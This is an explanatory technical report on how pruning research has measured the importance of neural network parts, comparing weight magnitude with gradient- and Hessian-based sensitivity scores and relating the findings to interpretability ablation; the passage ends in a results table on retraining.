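# Magnitude and sensitivity as measures of importance in neural networks: lessons from pruning for interpretability

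## What does it mean for part of a neural network to be important?

Pruning means removing parts of a trained neural network while trying to preserve its performance. Engineers have done this since the late 1980s to make networks smaller and cheaper to run. To decide which parts to remove, they need a measure of how much each part matters. Two kinds of measure have competed from the start: magnitude, which is how large a part's numbers are, and sensitivity, which is how much the network's results change when those numbers change. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what happens inside a network, now rank its parts in much the same ways, so decades of pruning experiments are relevant to their work too.

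### Weights, activations and the loss

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers of units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations vary with the input. *A Survey on Deep Neural Network Pruning* (Cheng, Zhang and Shi, 2023) lists over 23 million parameters, nearly all of them weights, for the image-recognition network ResNet-50, and 175 billion for the language model GPT-3.

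Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce the loss, a single number that measures the gap between the network's output and the right answer. For language models, researchers often report perplexity, a rescaled loss that measures how badly the model predicts text. A backward pass through the layers computes the gradient, which is, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight changed slightly. Training then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many examples.

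Gradients take little compute, because one backward pass yields them for all the weights at once. But they describe the effect of small changes to the weights, and deleting a weight is usually not a small change. The second derivatives of the loss, which form a matrix called the Hessian, describe how the loss curves as the weights change, and they help somewhat with larger changes.

### What pruning removes

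The usual procedure is to train the network, prune it, and then retrain (or fine-tune) it so that the remaining weights can make up for the missing ones. Removing a weight means setting it to zero and keeping it there. A mask records which weights are kept and which are removed, and the sparsity is the fraction set to zero. For large language models, retraining often takes too much compute. *SparseSwaps* (Zimmer, Roux and colleagues, 2025) describes the alternative that has replaced it, which is to run a small set of inputs, called calibration data, through the model, use the activations to estimate which weights matter, and prune without retraining.

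The size of the removed pieces matters in practice. Unstructured pruning deletes individual weights anywhere in the network. This is very flexible, but as Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues (2021) explain in *Sparsity in Deep Learning*, the computer has to store the positions of the surviving weights, and hardware designed for full matrices handles the result inefficiently. Structured pruning deletes whole neurons or whole attention heads. Attention heads carry information between positions in a text in a transformer, the design behind today's language models. Deleting a neuron removes a full row or column of weights and leaves an ordinary, smaller network. A component is any part that someone can score and remove, from a single weight up to a layer.

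### The removal effect, and why researchers estimate it

The most direct way to find out what a component does for a network is to remove it. In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky defined the relevance of a unit as the network's error without the unit minus its error with it. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, which introduced an early method for pruning single weights, Le Cun, Denker and Solla called the same quantity saliency. This report uses the general term "removal effect" for the measured change in loss or output when a component is removed.

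Whether the sign of that change in loss matters depends on the purpose. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) distinguishes a signed version from an absolute one. If deleting a component lowers the loss, the signed version ranks it among the first to remove, while the absolute version ranks it as highly as a component whose deletion would raise the loss by the same amount. An engineer may well prefer the signed version, but someone trying to explain the network has reason to keep the absolute one, since a component that makes the output worse still affects it.

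To measure the effect of removing a component, we have to run the network on the examples again without it, so the computation needed to measure every component grows with their number. Le Cun and colleagues called this "prohibitively laborious" for a network with 2,578 free parameters. Computers are faster now, but networks are also much larger. At one test a second, testing each of GPT-3's parameters would take more than 5,500 years. Testing every layer is more practical because there are only a few dozen. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) removed each layer in turn and re-ran ten datasets.

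Knowing the effect of removing each component on its own is not enough to choose the best *set* to remove. Suppose two weights always contribute +9 and −9 to the sum inside a neuron. Removing either one shifts the sum by 9, but removing both leaves it unchanged. Guaranteeing the best choice therefore requires comparing sets, and the number of ways to delete half the weights of Le Cun's small network has about 775 digits. Zimmer and colleagues point out that the problem is NP-hard even for the weights feeding a single neuron, meaning that no known method solves large cases in reasonable time. In *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, Feng, Tao and Wang (2024) searched exhaustively in a toy network with ten filters per layer, where a filter is the image-network counterpart of a neuron. This was feasible because there are only 252 ways to choose five filters out of ten.

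### Magnitude and sensitivity scores

Researchers who can't test each part of a network by removing it need a shortcut. A magnitude score uses only size: the absolute value of a weight, the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's weights, or the size of an activation. A sensitivity score uses derivatives of the loss or output to estimate the effect of removing a part without actually removing it.

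Magnitude and sensitivity can rank the same weights differently. Suppose a landlord estimates a flat's monthly heating bill, in euros, as 0.50 times the floor area in square metres plus 20 times the number of fireplaces. By magnitude, the weight of 20 is forty times as important as the weight of 0.50. But for a flat of 80 square metres with no fireplace, removing the 20 leaves the estimate at €40, while removing the 0.50 reduces it to zero. Magnitude also depends on the choice of units. If the landlord had measured the floor in square centimetres, the weight of 0.50 would have been 0.00005 and would have given the same estimate. A sensitivity score uses the effect of a small change in a weight to estimate the effect of removing it. Lowering the 0.50 by one per cent reduces the estimate by 40 cents, which scales up to €40 for full removal, while lowering the 20 by one per cent has no effect.

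The nudge can also mislead. If the formula includes a minimum charge of €30, deleting the 0.50 lowers the bill by only €10, but the estimate from the nudge is still €40.

Mozer and Smolensky listed several ways in which a neuron with large outgoing weights can turn out not to matter. Its contributions may cancel each other. The neurons it feeds may already be so strongly on or off that more input hardly changes them, or they may have only weak outgoing connections themselves. Or its activation may vary so little that a constant could replace it. They then showed the gap between weight size and importance in a network with four inputs, where input A alone determined the right answer and two of the others were merely correlated with it. Averaged over 100 training runs, the weight on A was 3.15 and the weight on input C was 0.83, a ratio of about four to one. Removing A raised the error by 5.36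 and removing C raised it by 0.06, a ratio of about ninety to one. The largest weight was on the right input, but the weights greatly overstated the usefulness of the redundant ones. The gradient-based estimate for A was only 0.46, less than a tenth of the measured effect, yet it separated A from the rest as cleanly as the real removals did, which shows that a score can be badly off in scale and still be good enough for ranking.

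### Three questions behind one word

Researchers may call a component important because removing it immediately changes the loss, causes damage that remains after retraining, or changes a particular behaviour. A component can be important in one of these senses but not in another.

Saliency and relevance measure the immediate change, and most sensitivity scores are meant to do the same. Using it to plan a pruning run with retraining also assumes that a network damaged less at first will end up better. Hoefler and colleagues illustrate the problem with this assumption using ResNet-50, pruned in steps to 95% sparsity. A method based on second derivatives did much better than magnitude pruning right after each step, but retraining closed most of the gap before the next step, and the final difference was 0.4 percentage points of accuracy.

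Feng and colleagues trained some 37,000 models to test whether the loss immediately after pruning predicts accuracy after retraining. They applied random masks, each removing a set of filters, and ranked the masks by immediate loss and by final accuracy. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which runs from −1 for opposite orders to +1 for identical ones, so a good predictor should give a strongly negative value. The coefficient was −0.76 in the toy network when they removed a fifth of one layer's filters, but 0.02, 0.01 and 0.19 in three standard image networks. In one of these, VGG19, 71% of the sampled masks led to higher final accuracy than the mask with the lowest immediate loss.

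That is strong evidence against trusting the immediate loss. However, random masks of equal sparsity may all be of similar, middling quality, so a weak correlation among them does not show that a carefully chosen mask would gain nothing. In the other two networks, the mask with the lowest immediate loss still beat roughly three quarters of the random masks in one and three fifths in the other. Feng and colleagues also accept that immediate loss remains a sound target when the network is not retrained, which is now the usual case for large language models.

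A component can matter a great deal for one kind of input but have little effect on the average loss. Hinostroza and colleagues found that removing block 14 of the language model OLMo cut accuracy by about 41% on MathInstruct, a mathematics dataset, and by about 1% on CodeAlpaca, a programming dataset. Removing block 23 of another model, Mistral, raised accuracy on MathInstruct by about 25% and lowered it on CodeAlpaca by about 6%.

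In 1988, Mozer and Smolensky trained a network to switch on when inputs A and B were both on, and also when all four inputs were off. One hidden neuron came to handle the rule and another the exception. The exception neuron's estimated relevance was 0.17, compared with 1.49 for the other. It was the obvious one to prune, since the network would still get 15 of 16 cases right without it. But it is the one neuron a researcher would need to study to find out why the network switches on when every input is off.

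Interpretability mostly concerns particular behaviours of a network as it is, and retraining makes these harder to study because it changes the network. In another of Mozer and Smolensky's experiments, a network classified toy trains as eastbound or westbound from seven features and used nearly all of them. After trimming and retraining, it used only a minimal pair of features in all 100 runs, whereas random removal would have left such a pair in 9.5% of runs. The pair is all the task requires, but it describes the original network poorly because that network also relied on most of the other features.

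### Ablation, and what to put in the gap

Interpretability researchers usually remove a component by ablation, which means replacing its activation while the model runs and seeing what changes. Zero-ablation replaces the activation with zero, and mean-ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) compares the ablated model's predictions with the original model's instead of with the correct answers, which is sensible if the aim is to explain the model, including its mistakes.

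The replacement value matters because the components of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) introduced this idea. If a component normally adds roughly the same vector on every input, later layers come to depend on that vector. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) uses this to explain why zero-ablating even an irrelevant component can disturb relevant ones in later layers, and why mean-ablation is less disruptive.

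Li and Janson separate two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion removes information about the input, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing happens when the replacement value disrupts later layers. To keep spoofing low, they searched for the constant that damages the model's performance least. They tested this on a task where the small language model GPT-2 has to work out which of two people receives an object. For the median component, that constant did 11% as much damage as zero-ablation and 33% as much as mean-ablation. Most of the damage from zero-ablation on that task was therefore an artefact of inserting a zero. This is less of a problem for pruning, because a pruned component does contribute zero in the finished network.

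### Why interpretability has pruning's problem

Besides neurons and attention heads, researchers try to explain the features of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few directions, chosen from thousands it has learned. Each direction is an SAE feature and has its own activation value on each input. Researchers hope to match features to recognisable concepts, and they can ablate a feature or add more of it to steer the model. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, observe that people usually choose features whose activations are associated with a behaviour, and then use them to change that behaviour.

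With thousands of features, at many positions in a text and in many layers, testing them all is as impractical as it was for weights. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, note that the computation needed to test every component grows in proportion to the number of components and can become prohibitive in the largest models. They study a familiar kind of shortcut, a sensitivity score for activations called an attribution score, which multiplies a change in activation by the gradient of the output.

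Some interpretability methods for finding circuits come quite directly from pruning. A circuit is a small part of a model that suffices for one task. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) includes a comparison with a method that ranks attention heads by a score devised for pruning them, then keeps the top few as the predicted circuit. ACDC, a widely used procedure described in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), goes through a model's internal connections and deletes each one whose removal changes the output by less than a set threshold. This is the same as pruning, except that it targets a narrow task and the model isn't retrained.

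But a bad score is easier to notice in pruning than in interpretability. If an engineer prunes the wrong components, the smaller network performs badly. An interpretability researcher who keeps the wrong ones gets a plausible-looking list of parts, and can't tell that it's wrong without running ablations. For example, layer 16 of OLMo barely changes the direction of the vectors that pass through it, so it ranks among the least relevant layers by a popular measure based on that change. When Hinostroza and colleagues removed it, accuracy fell by an average of 66% across ten datasets.

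## When is a small weight safe to remove?

How much the loss changes when we set a weight to zero depends on how far the weight has to move and how sensitive the loss is to that move. Magnitude pruning, which deletes the smallest weights, uses only the distance. This works well enough if the loss is about equally sensitive to all the weights, but it can fail badly otherwise. Optimal Brain Damage (1989) and its successor, Optimal Brain Surgeon (1992), give formulas for the change in loss, which make magnitude pruning's assumption of equal sensitivity explicit.

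### Three assumptions and a formula

A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a point by adding up its slope, its curvature and ever finer corrections. Le Cun and colleagues applied one to the loss E of a trained network. If each weight wᵢ changes by an amount δwᵢ, the loss changes by

δE = Σ gᵢδwᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδwᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδwᵢδwⱼ + higher-order terms

where the last sum runs over all pairs of different weights. Here gᵢ is the gradient for weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature of the loss along that weight. The number hᵢⱼ is the Hessian's entry for two different weights, and it describes how changing one alters the effect of changing the other. Deleting weight i means setting δwᵢ to −wᵢ.

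For a network with 2,600 parameters, the Hessian has about 6.5 million entries, so Le Cun and colleagues simplified. They assumed that training had reached a minimum of the loss, where every gradient is zero, which removes the sum with the gradients. They assumed that the effects of separate deletions simply add up, which removes the sum over pairs. And they assumed that the loss is close to a quadratic function, which removes the higher-order terms. What remains for a single deleted weight is the Optimal Brain Damage saliency:

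saliency = ½hw²

A backward pass much like the one for gradients gives all the curvatures in about the same time. It calculates a weight's curvature on a given example as cx², where x is the activation the weight multiplies and c depends only on the receiving neuron. The saliency is therefore ½c(wx)², so it depends on the size of the weight's contribution, wx, as in the heating-bill example.

If a neuron adds two weighted inputs and the loss is half the mean squared error, the curvature for each weight is the mean square of its input. Suppose the inputs are uncorrelated, with mean squares of 100 and 0.01, and training has settled on weights of 0.1 and 2. Magnitude pruning removes the 0.1 weight. But the saliency of that weight is ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5, while that of the larger one is ½ × 0.01 × 2² = 0.02, so removing the smaller weight increases the loss 25 times as much. The formula is exact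 here because the loss is quadratic and uncorrelated inputs leave no interaction between the weights.

Magnitude ranks two weights correctly when the larger weight also has the larger ½hw². If one weight is k times as large as the other, the smaller one matters more only if its curvature is over k² times as high. A weight a tenth the size of another, for instance, needs more than a hundred times the curvature. In the example, the small weight needed more than 400 times the curvature of the large one and had 10,000 times. Magnitude therefore gets the order right when curvature varies little compared with the squares of the weights, or when it varies a lot but rises with the size of the weight. Li, Sattar and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exploring Weight Importance and Hessian Bias in Model Pruning* that ranking by magnitude and ranking by ½hw² give identical results if all the curvatures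 are equal.

Another remedy, used in *Magnitude and Uncertainty Pruning Criterion for Neural Networks* (2019), is to divide each weight by an estimate of its uncertainty, much as statisticians do when testing whether a regression coefficient differs from zero. Changing an input's unit from metres to kilometres multiplies the weight and its uncertainty by the same factor, so the ratio does not change.

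It is hard to say how much curvature varies in a large language model. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) compared 240 pairs of weights, each made up of an outlier and a randomly chosen weight from the same matrix, and estimated curvature by nudging each weight up and down and measuring the loss. The outlier's curvature was up to 74.5 times that of its partner. The paper presents this as support for its prediction that outliers have higher curvature, but the median ratio was 0.86, so the outlier had lower curvature in at least half the pairs. Numerical noise also widens the spread, so I would take these figures only as a hint that curvature varies widely.

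### A digit reader with 2,578 parameters

Le Cun and colleagues tested their formula on a network trained on about 9,300 examples to classify handwritten and printed digits. They deleted parameters in order of saliency and compared the rise in the loss with the sum of the saliencies. The two agreed well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. After that, the loss rose faster than predicted.

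"Optimal Brain Damage" gives two reasons why its formula becomes less accurate as more weights are deleted. The first is that interactions between deleted weights, which the formula ignores, become more important. With 800 deleted parameters, there are almost 320,000 pairs that could interact. The second is that the quadratic approximation gets worse when larger weights are deleted.

Even so, deleting by saliency raised the loss much less than deleting by magnitude. Random deletion raised it too much to plot on the same graph, so weight size did carry a good deal of information. Magnitude was probably at a disadvantage in this network because its 2,578 parameters were shared among about 100,000 connections, an average of some 39 each. The curvature of a shared parameter is the sum over all its connections, but its size doesn't show how many there are.

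Le Cun and colleagues removed a whole layer from an earlier, 10,000-parameter version of the network, based on charts of the saliencies. The mean squared error grew tenfold on the training set and by half on the test set, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits. A saliency estimates how removing a parameter affects one particular loss, and other measures of performance can improve even when that loss gets worse.

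Whether the gradient is zero also depends on how we define damage. *First-Order Error Matters* (2025) studied rounding the weights of the language model Llama3-8B to save memory, which uses the same Taylor series. Errors build up as the procedure changes one weight after another, and the correction due to the gradient was in places as large as the usual one. *CoCurve* (2026) proves that the gradient is exactly zero at the start if we instead define damage as divergence from the original model's outputs. This is because the original model has zero divergence from itself, and no change can lower it. Interpretability researchers often measure damage this way. Curvature and interactions are then the first terms in the series that matter, and a score based on the gradient at the original model would rate every component at zero.

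### Letting the other weights adjust

In 1992, Hassibi and Stork's *Second order derivatives for network pruning* dropped the assumption that weights don't interact. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, also adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for the removed one. For each weight q, it finds the change δw to all the weights that minimises the estimated damage ½δwᵀHδw, where H is the full Hessian, while setting weight q to zero.

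The standard technique for minimising under a condition introduces an extra unknown, the Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivatives to zero gives Hδw = −λe, where e is a vector with a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying both sides by the inverse Hessian H⁻¹ gives δw = −λH⁻¹e. Weight q has to change by exactly −w_q, which fixes λ at w_q/[H⁻¹]qq, where [H⁻¹]qq is the q-th number on the diagonal of the inverse. Putting this back in gives the update and the saliency:

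δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]qq) H⁻¹e

saliency = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]qq)

If H is diagonal, [H⁻¹]qq is 1/h and the saliency is again ½hw², as in Optimal Brain Damage. If every weight also has the same curvature c, the saliency is ½cw², so the ranking depends only on the weights' size, as in magnitude pruning. In general, the Optimal Brain Surgeon saliency is at most ½hw², because leaving the other weights unchanged is always an option.

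Interactions between weights can matter a lot when two inputs are nearly copies of each other. Let H be [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]], so that each weight has a curvature of 1 and the two interact strongly, and let both weights be 1. Removing one weight and leaving the other alone raises the loss by ½ × 1 × 1² = 0.5. If the other weight can adjust, the increase is 1²/(2[H⁻¹]qq). Here [H⁻¹]qq is 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.26, so the loss rises by only about 0.095. The adjustment raises the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9, which replaces most of the removed weight's contribution.

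Removing both weights raises the loss by ½(1 + 1 + 2 × 0.9) = 1.9, almost double the 1.0 we get by adding their separate saliencies. If the weights are instead 1 and −1, their contributions nearly cancel, the interaction changes sign, and removing both raises the loss by only ½(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.9) = 0.1.

| What we remove | Cost with weights 1 and 1 | Cost with weights 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| One weight, the other fixed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
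| One weight, the other adjusts | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Both, by adding up saliencies | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Both, with the interaction | 1.9 | 0.1 |

Any score that evaluates one weight at a time is the same in both cases. Optimal Brain Surgeon distinguishes them at its next step, when the remaining weight is 1.9 in one case and −0.1 in the other, with saliencies of about 1.8 and 0.005. For weights that must be removed together, *S$^3$* (2026) gives a group version of the formula, which yields the 1.9 and the 0.1 directly.

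### XOR, the MONK's problems and a photocopier

Hassibi and Stork compared the three methods on a nine-weight network that had learned XOR, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Each method picked a different weight to delete. The network still solved the problem perfectly after Optimal Brain Surgeon's deletion and update, but after either of the other two deletions, further training could not bring the error down to zero. When they trained the network from other starting points, magnitude or Optimal Brain Damage sometimes found the right weight, but only Optimal Brain Surgeon found it every time. Almost none of the weights in such a small network are redundant, so this test probably exaggerates how much a single wrong deletion matters in a large network.

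The MONK's problems are three benchmarks in which a classifier has to learn a logical rule from examples. Optimal Brain Surgeon cut the networks for them from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4, with no change in accuracy on the training or test data. These results compare the pruned networks only with the unpruned ones, so they don't show how many weights magnitude pruning could have removed without losing accuracy. Hassibi and Stork suggested that networks this small would let people recover the logical rules behind the data, an early argument for pruning as an aid to interpretation.

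In a 1993 follow-up, *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, Hassibi, Stork and colleagues compared their method with Optimal Brain Damage. In one test, a 65-weight network for controlling a photocopier had an error of 0.0124 before pruning. Its test error was 0.023 after Optimal Brain Damage cut it to 34 weights, with retraining along the way, but its error was only 0.012 when Optimal Brain Surgeon cut it to the same size. On another network, with 64 weights, Optimal Brain Surgeon did well for about two dozen deletions and then deteriorated. Hassibi and colleagues thought the quadratic approximation might no longer have been accurate by that point.

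The main obstacle to using the method on larger networks is the size of the Hessian, which has one entry for every pair of weights, or about 3 × 10²² entries for GPT-3. Hassibi and Stork showed how to build up the inverse in one pass through the training data, but the computation per example still grows with the square of the number of weights.

Most of those entries may be negligible. In *Towards Quantifying the Hessian Structure of Neural Networks*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in experiments with small networks that the large entries clustered in blocks, one per neuron, and that these blocks persisted through training. They also proved that in networks with random starting weights, interactions between weights in different neurons of the same layer become weaker, relative to those between weights in the same neuron, as the number of output classes grows. Language models have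 tens of thousands of classes, one for each possible next piece of text.

So weights that feed different neurons may hardly interact, but weights that feed the same neuron can interact strongly. In a linear model with squared error, their block of the Hessian consists of the average products of their inputs, so two weights interact strongly whenever their inputs tend to be large together. This fits with Hassibi and Stork's finding that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they tried, and it suggests that Optimal Brain Damage goes wrong by ignoring interactions between weights that feed the same neuron. Recent versions of Optimal Brain Surgeon, such as *OBS-Diff* (2025) for image generators, work on one layer at a time and compute the Hessian from that layer's inputs.

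### Choosing well or compensating well

Optimal Brain Surgeon still picks one weight at a time. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) looked for the best set of weights to remove together. They started from a set close to the one magnitude pruning would choose, then swapped weights in and out whenever a swap reduced the estimated increase in loss from removing the whole set, including interactions between weights. This favours sets of weights that cancel each other, like the 1 and −1 above.

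On a small digit-classification network with 94% accuracy, accounting for interactions between deleted weights made no difference at 50% sparsity. At 90% sparsity, it gave 92.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for magnitude pruning, and at 98% sparsity it gave 67%, compared with 32%. We would expect this from the Taylor series, since the number of interacting pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of deletions.

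The results were different on MobileNet, a larger image network with an accuracy of 72% before pruning. At 70% sparsity, accuracy fell to 6.8% with magnitude pruning and 7.6% with the jointly chosen set. Yu and colleagues then updated the surviving weights to compensate, as Optimal Brain Surgeon does, but for many deletions at once. After this update, removing the smallest weights worked about as well as removing the jointly chosen set: accuracy rose to 55.5% and 55.1%, respectively.

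Successful pruning is weak evidence that the deleted weights were idle. The weights that magnitude pruning removed from MobileNet were doing a great deal, since the network was almost useless without them, but the surviving weights could be adjusted to replace them. Retraining gives the surviving weights even more freedom to compensate, so good accuracy after retraining is even weaker evidence that the deleted weights were idle.

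### Changing a weight's size without changing the network

A ReLU neuron adds a constant, called its bias, to the weighted sum of its inputs, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise. If we multiply the neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten, its activation becomes ten times as large on every input. If we then divide its outgoing weights by ten, the network computes exactly the same function as before. But if we measure importance by magnitude, the incoming weights now appear ten times as important and the outgoing weights a tenth as important.

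Curvature corrects for this. When the incoming weights are ten times as large, adding 0.01 to one of them changes the output a tenth as much as before. The curvature h is then a hundredth of what it was and w² is a hundred times as large, so ½hw² stays the same. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations* that this holds for any such rescaling. They also warn that it requires the exact curvatures. If the curvatures are estimated from a single random vector to save compute, ½hw² generally changes when the weights are rescaled.

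Gonon and colleagues tested this rescaling on ResNet-18, an image network. For each of many filters, they chose a factor of 1, 128 or 4,096 at random and rescaled the incoming and outgoing weights without changing the network's function. Then they removed the smallest weights and retrained the rest from an early stage of training. With 20% of the weights removed, the rescaling made almost no difference to accuracy. With 40% removed, it lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 63.1%, and with 80% removed, from 66.5% to 15.8%.

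They also tested their own score, which needs no data. To score a weight, they take every path through the network that includes it, multiply the sizes of the weights along each path, and add up the products. Rescaling cancels out of these products, so at 80% sparsity the score gave 66.0% accuracy with or without rescaling. This was slightly below what magnitude achieved without rescaling.

Neighbouring filters in trained networks don't differ in scale by a factor of 4,096, so the drop to 15.8% doesn't show how well magnitude pruning works in practice. But magnitude pruning worked well on the original ResNet-18 only because training had left its weights on comparable scales, and a network can compute the same function with weights on very different scales.

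The problem also affects ranking neurons by how strongly they respond. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) shows that rescaling can put a network's ReLU neurons in any order by activation variance, as long as none of the variances is zero. A neuron's activation affects the rest of the network only through its outgoing weights. Multiplying each variance by the sum of the squares of those weights gives a measure that rescaling doesn't change, because the scaling factors cancel.

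### Weights that matter more as they shrink

Rescaling a trained network changes how important its weights look, and Li and colleagues found that rescaling a network before training also changes which weights learn. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 ReLU neurons on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. All the networks initially computed the same function, but in each one they had multiplied the input layer's weights by some factor and divided the output layer's weights by the same factor. Training hardly changed the overall size of either layer's weights.

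To find out how much each layer had learned, the researchers reset it to its starting values and measured how much the loss rose. Setting a whole layer to zero would not have measured this, because the network would have had no output left. The larger they had made the input layer's weights, the less the loss rose when they reset them. The learning had moved to the output layer, whose weights had become smaller.

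Small output weights receive large activations, so a slight change to one of them moves the output a long way. The loss therefore has high curvature there, and gradient descent makes most of its progress by adjusting those weights. In their "Larger Hessian Wins More" theorem, Li and colleagues prove that if a group of weights has only a small share κ of the total curvature, its share of the improvement by the end of training is at most about 8κ². In their networks, multiplying the input weights by a factor s makes the input layer's κ fall roughly as 1/s⁴, so doubling s cuts the limit by a factor of about 256. The theorem applies to networks so large that either layer alone could fit the training data.

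Magnitude pruning with one threshold for the whole network did as well as pruning by ½hw² only when both layers had started at the usual, similar scale. With a large enough factor, it removed the entire output layer, where most of the learning had happened and without which the network can't produce anything. Pruning each layer separately avoids removing the whole layer. Pruning by ½hw² gave stable results across the whole range of factors.

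However, ½hw² didn't follow the shift in learning either. The ratio of its totals for the two layers stayed about the same whatever the factor. The measure estimates the effect of deleting weights from the finished network, which can differ from how much those weights contributed during training.

Li and colleagues also found a case in which curvature did worse than magnitude. They fitted a linear model with 1,000 weights to only 600 examples, too few to determine the weights, and rescaled the inputs for the most important tenth of the weights. Multiplying these inputs by five made their weights small, so magnitude pruning removed them and failed badly when it could keep only a few weights. Hessian-based pruning did better than it had without the rescaling. Halving the inputs instead hurt both methods, and Hessian-based pruning did worse than magnitude pruning. With too few examples, training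 favours inputs with large values, so the model relied too little on the halved inputs, and a score that reflects the model's reliance ranked their weights too low. Magnitude pruning benefited from a coincidence, since halving an input tends to make its weight larger.

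## Why did magnitude pruning do so well in deep networks?

The formulas published in 1989 and 1992 implied that sensitivity scores were better than magnitude for choosing which weights to prune, and the small experiments published with them supported this. But when researchers returned to pruning in the 2010s, with networks thousands of times as large, the standard method was to delete the smallest weights, and they struggled to beat it with more elaborate methods. One reason is that retraining repairs most of the extra damage from magnitude pruning. Another is that ordinary training makes a weight's size carry some of the information in a sensitivity score. Sensitivity scores also become unreliable when many weights are removed at once, and poorly controlled comparisons hid many of the remaining differences between methods.

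### From cheap shortcut to standard baseline

In *Learning both Weights and Connections for Efficient Neural Networks* (2015), Han, Pool and colleagues trained image networks, deleted every weight whose magnitude was below a threshold, retrained the rest and repeated the cycle. This reduced AlexNet from 61 million parameters to 6.7 million and VGG-16 from 138 million to 10.3 million, with no loss of accuracy. They knew of Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon, but noted that the second derivatives these methods use need additional computation.

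Much of magnitude pruning's success came from retraining. Pruning alone could only halve the number of weights in AlexNet before accuracy fell. Retraining after a single round of pruning allowed a fivefold reduction, and alternating between pruning and retraining allowed a ninefold one. Retraining the pruned AlexNet took 173 hours, more than twice as long as training the original.

Han and colleagues also found early evidence that accuracy right after pruning is a poor guide to accuracy after retraining. To discourage large weights during training, they tried an L1 penalty, which is proportional to a weight's absolute size, and an L2 penalty, which is proportional to its square. L1 pushes more weights close to zero and gave better accuracy right after pruning, but L2 gave better accuracy after retraining.

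In *The State of Sparsity in Deep Neural Networks*, Gale, Elsen and Hooker (2019) compared magnitude pruning with two more elaborate methods, running over 4,000 experiments on ResNet-50 and on a transformer that translates English into German. Variational dropout adds noise to the weights during training, learns a noise level for each one, and removes the noisiest. L0 regularisation penalises the number of nonzero weights. Magnitude pruning gave the best translations at high sparsity, and training with it was 1.24 times as fast as with L0 regularisation and 1.65 times as fast as with variational dropout. On ResNet-50, L0 regularisation failed, and variational dropout beat magnitude pruning only at very high sparsity. Hoefler and colleagues report that the tuned magnitude method reached 76.5% accuracy at 80% sparsity and 75.2% at 90%, compared with 76.7% for the unpruned network.

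The study showed that magnitude was a strong baseline, but neither of the rival methods it tested used a gradient or Hessian score, the kinds of score favoured on theoretical grounds.

The rest of the literature could not settle the question either. *What is the State of Neural Network Pruning?* (Blalock, Gonzalez Ortiz et al., 2020) reviewed 81 pruning papers and found 195 different combinations of dataset and network. More than a quarter of the papers did not compare their method with any earlier one, and another quarter compared theirs with only one. Published results for ResNet-50 varied nearly as much between different ways of carrying out magnitude pruning and retraining as between different pruning methods.

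Blalock and colleagues pruned over 800 networks under controlled conditions, ranking weights either by magnitude or by |w·g|, the magnitude of the weight times its gradient. Ranking by magnitude usually gave higher accuracy, but on a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the gradient score did best when the network was compressed less than tenfold. At sixteenfold compression, the gradient score gave 88% accuracy with one random seed and 61% with another. They had computed the gradients on a single batch of images, so the ranking depended on which images were in the batch.

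### What retraining does to the advantage of a better score

*Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (Laurent, Ballas and colleagues, 2020) tested directly whether preserving the loss leads to a better final network. The experiments used a small network for MNIST digits and two larger ones, VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet, for CIFAR-10. The researchers removed 98.85% of the weights from the MNIST network and 95.6% from the other two, then retrained them with the original settings. They ran each experiment five times.

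Besides magnitude and the Optimal Brain Damage saliency, they tried a first-order score, |w·g|, and a second-order score, |−gw + ½hw²|. The second-order score is the Optimal Brain Damage formula with the gradient term put back, since training often stops before the loss reaches a minimum. The table shows how many percentage points pruning by each score added to the validation error, the error on examples held back from training.

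| Network | Score | Added error before retraining | Added error after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST network | Magnitude | 72.1 | 2.4 |
| | First-order | 16.4 | 1.9 |
| | Second-order | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| VGG11 | Magnitude | 56.2 | 0.2 |
| | First-order | 5.9 | −0.3 |
| | Second-order | 5.9 | −0.1 |
| ResNet | Magnitude | 74.1 | 0.2 |
| | First-order | 26.8 | 0.1 |
| | Second-order | 21.5 | 0.2 |

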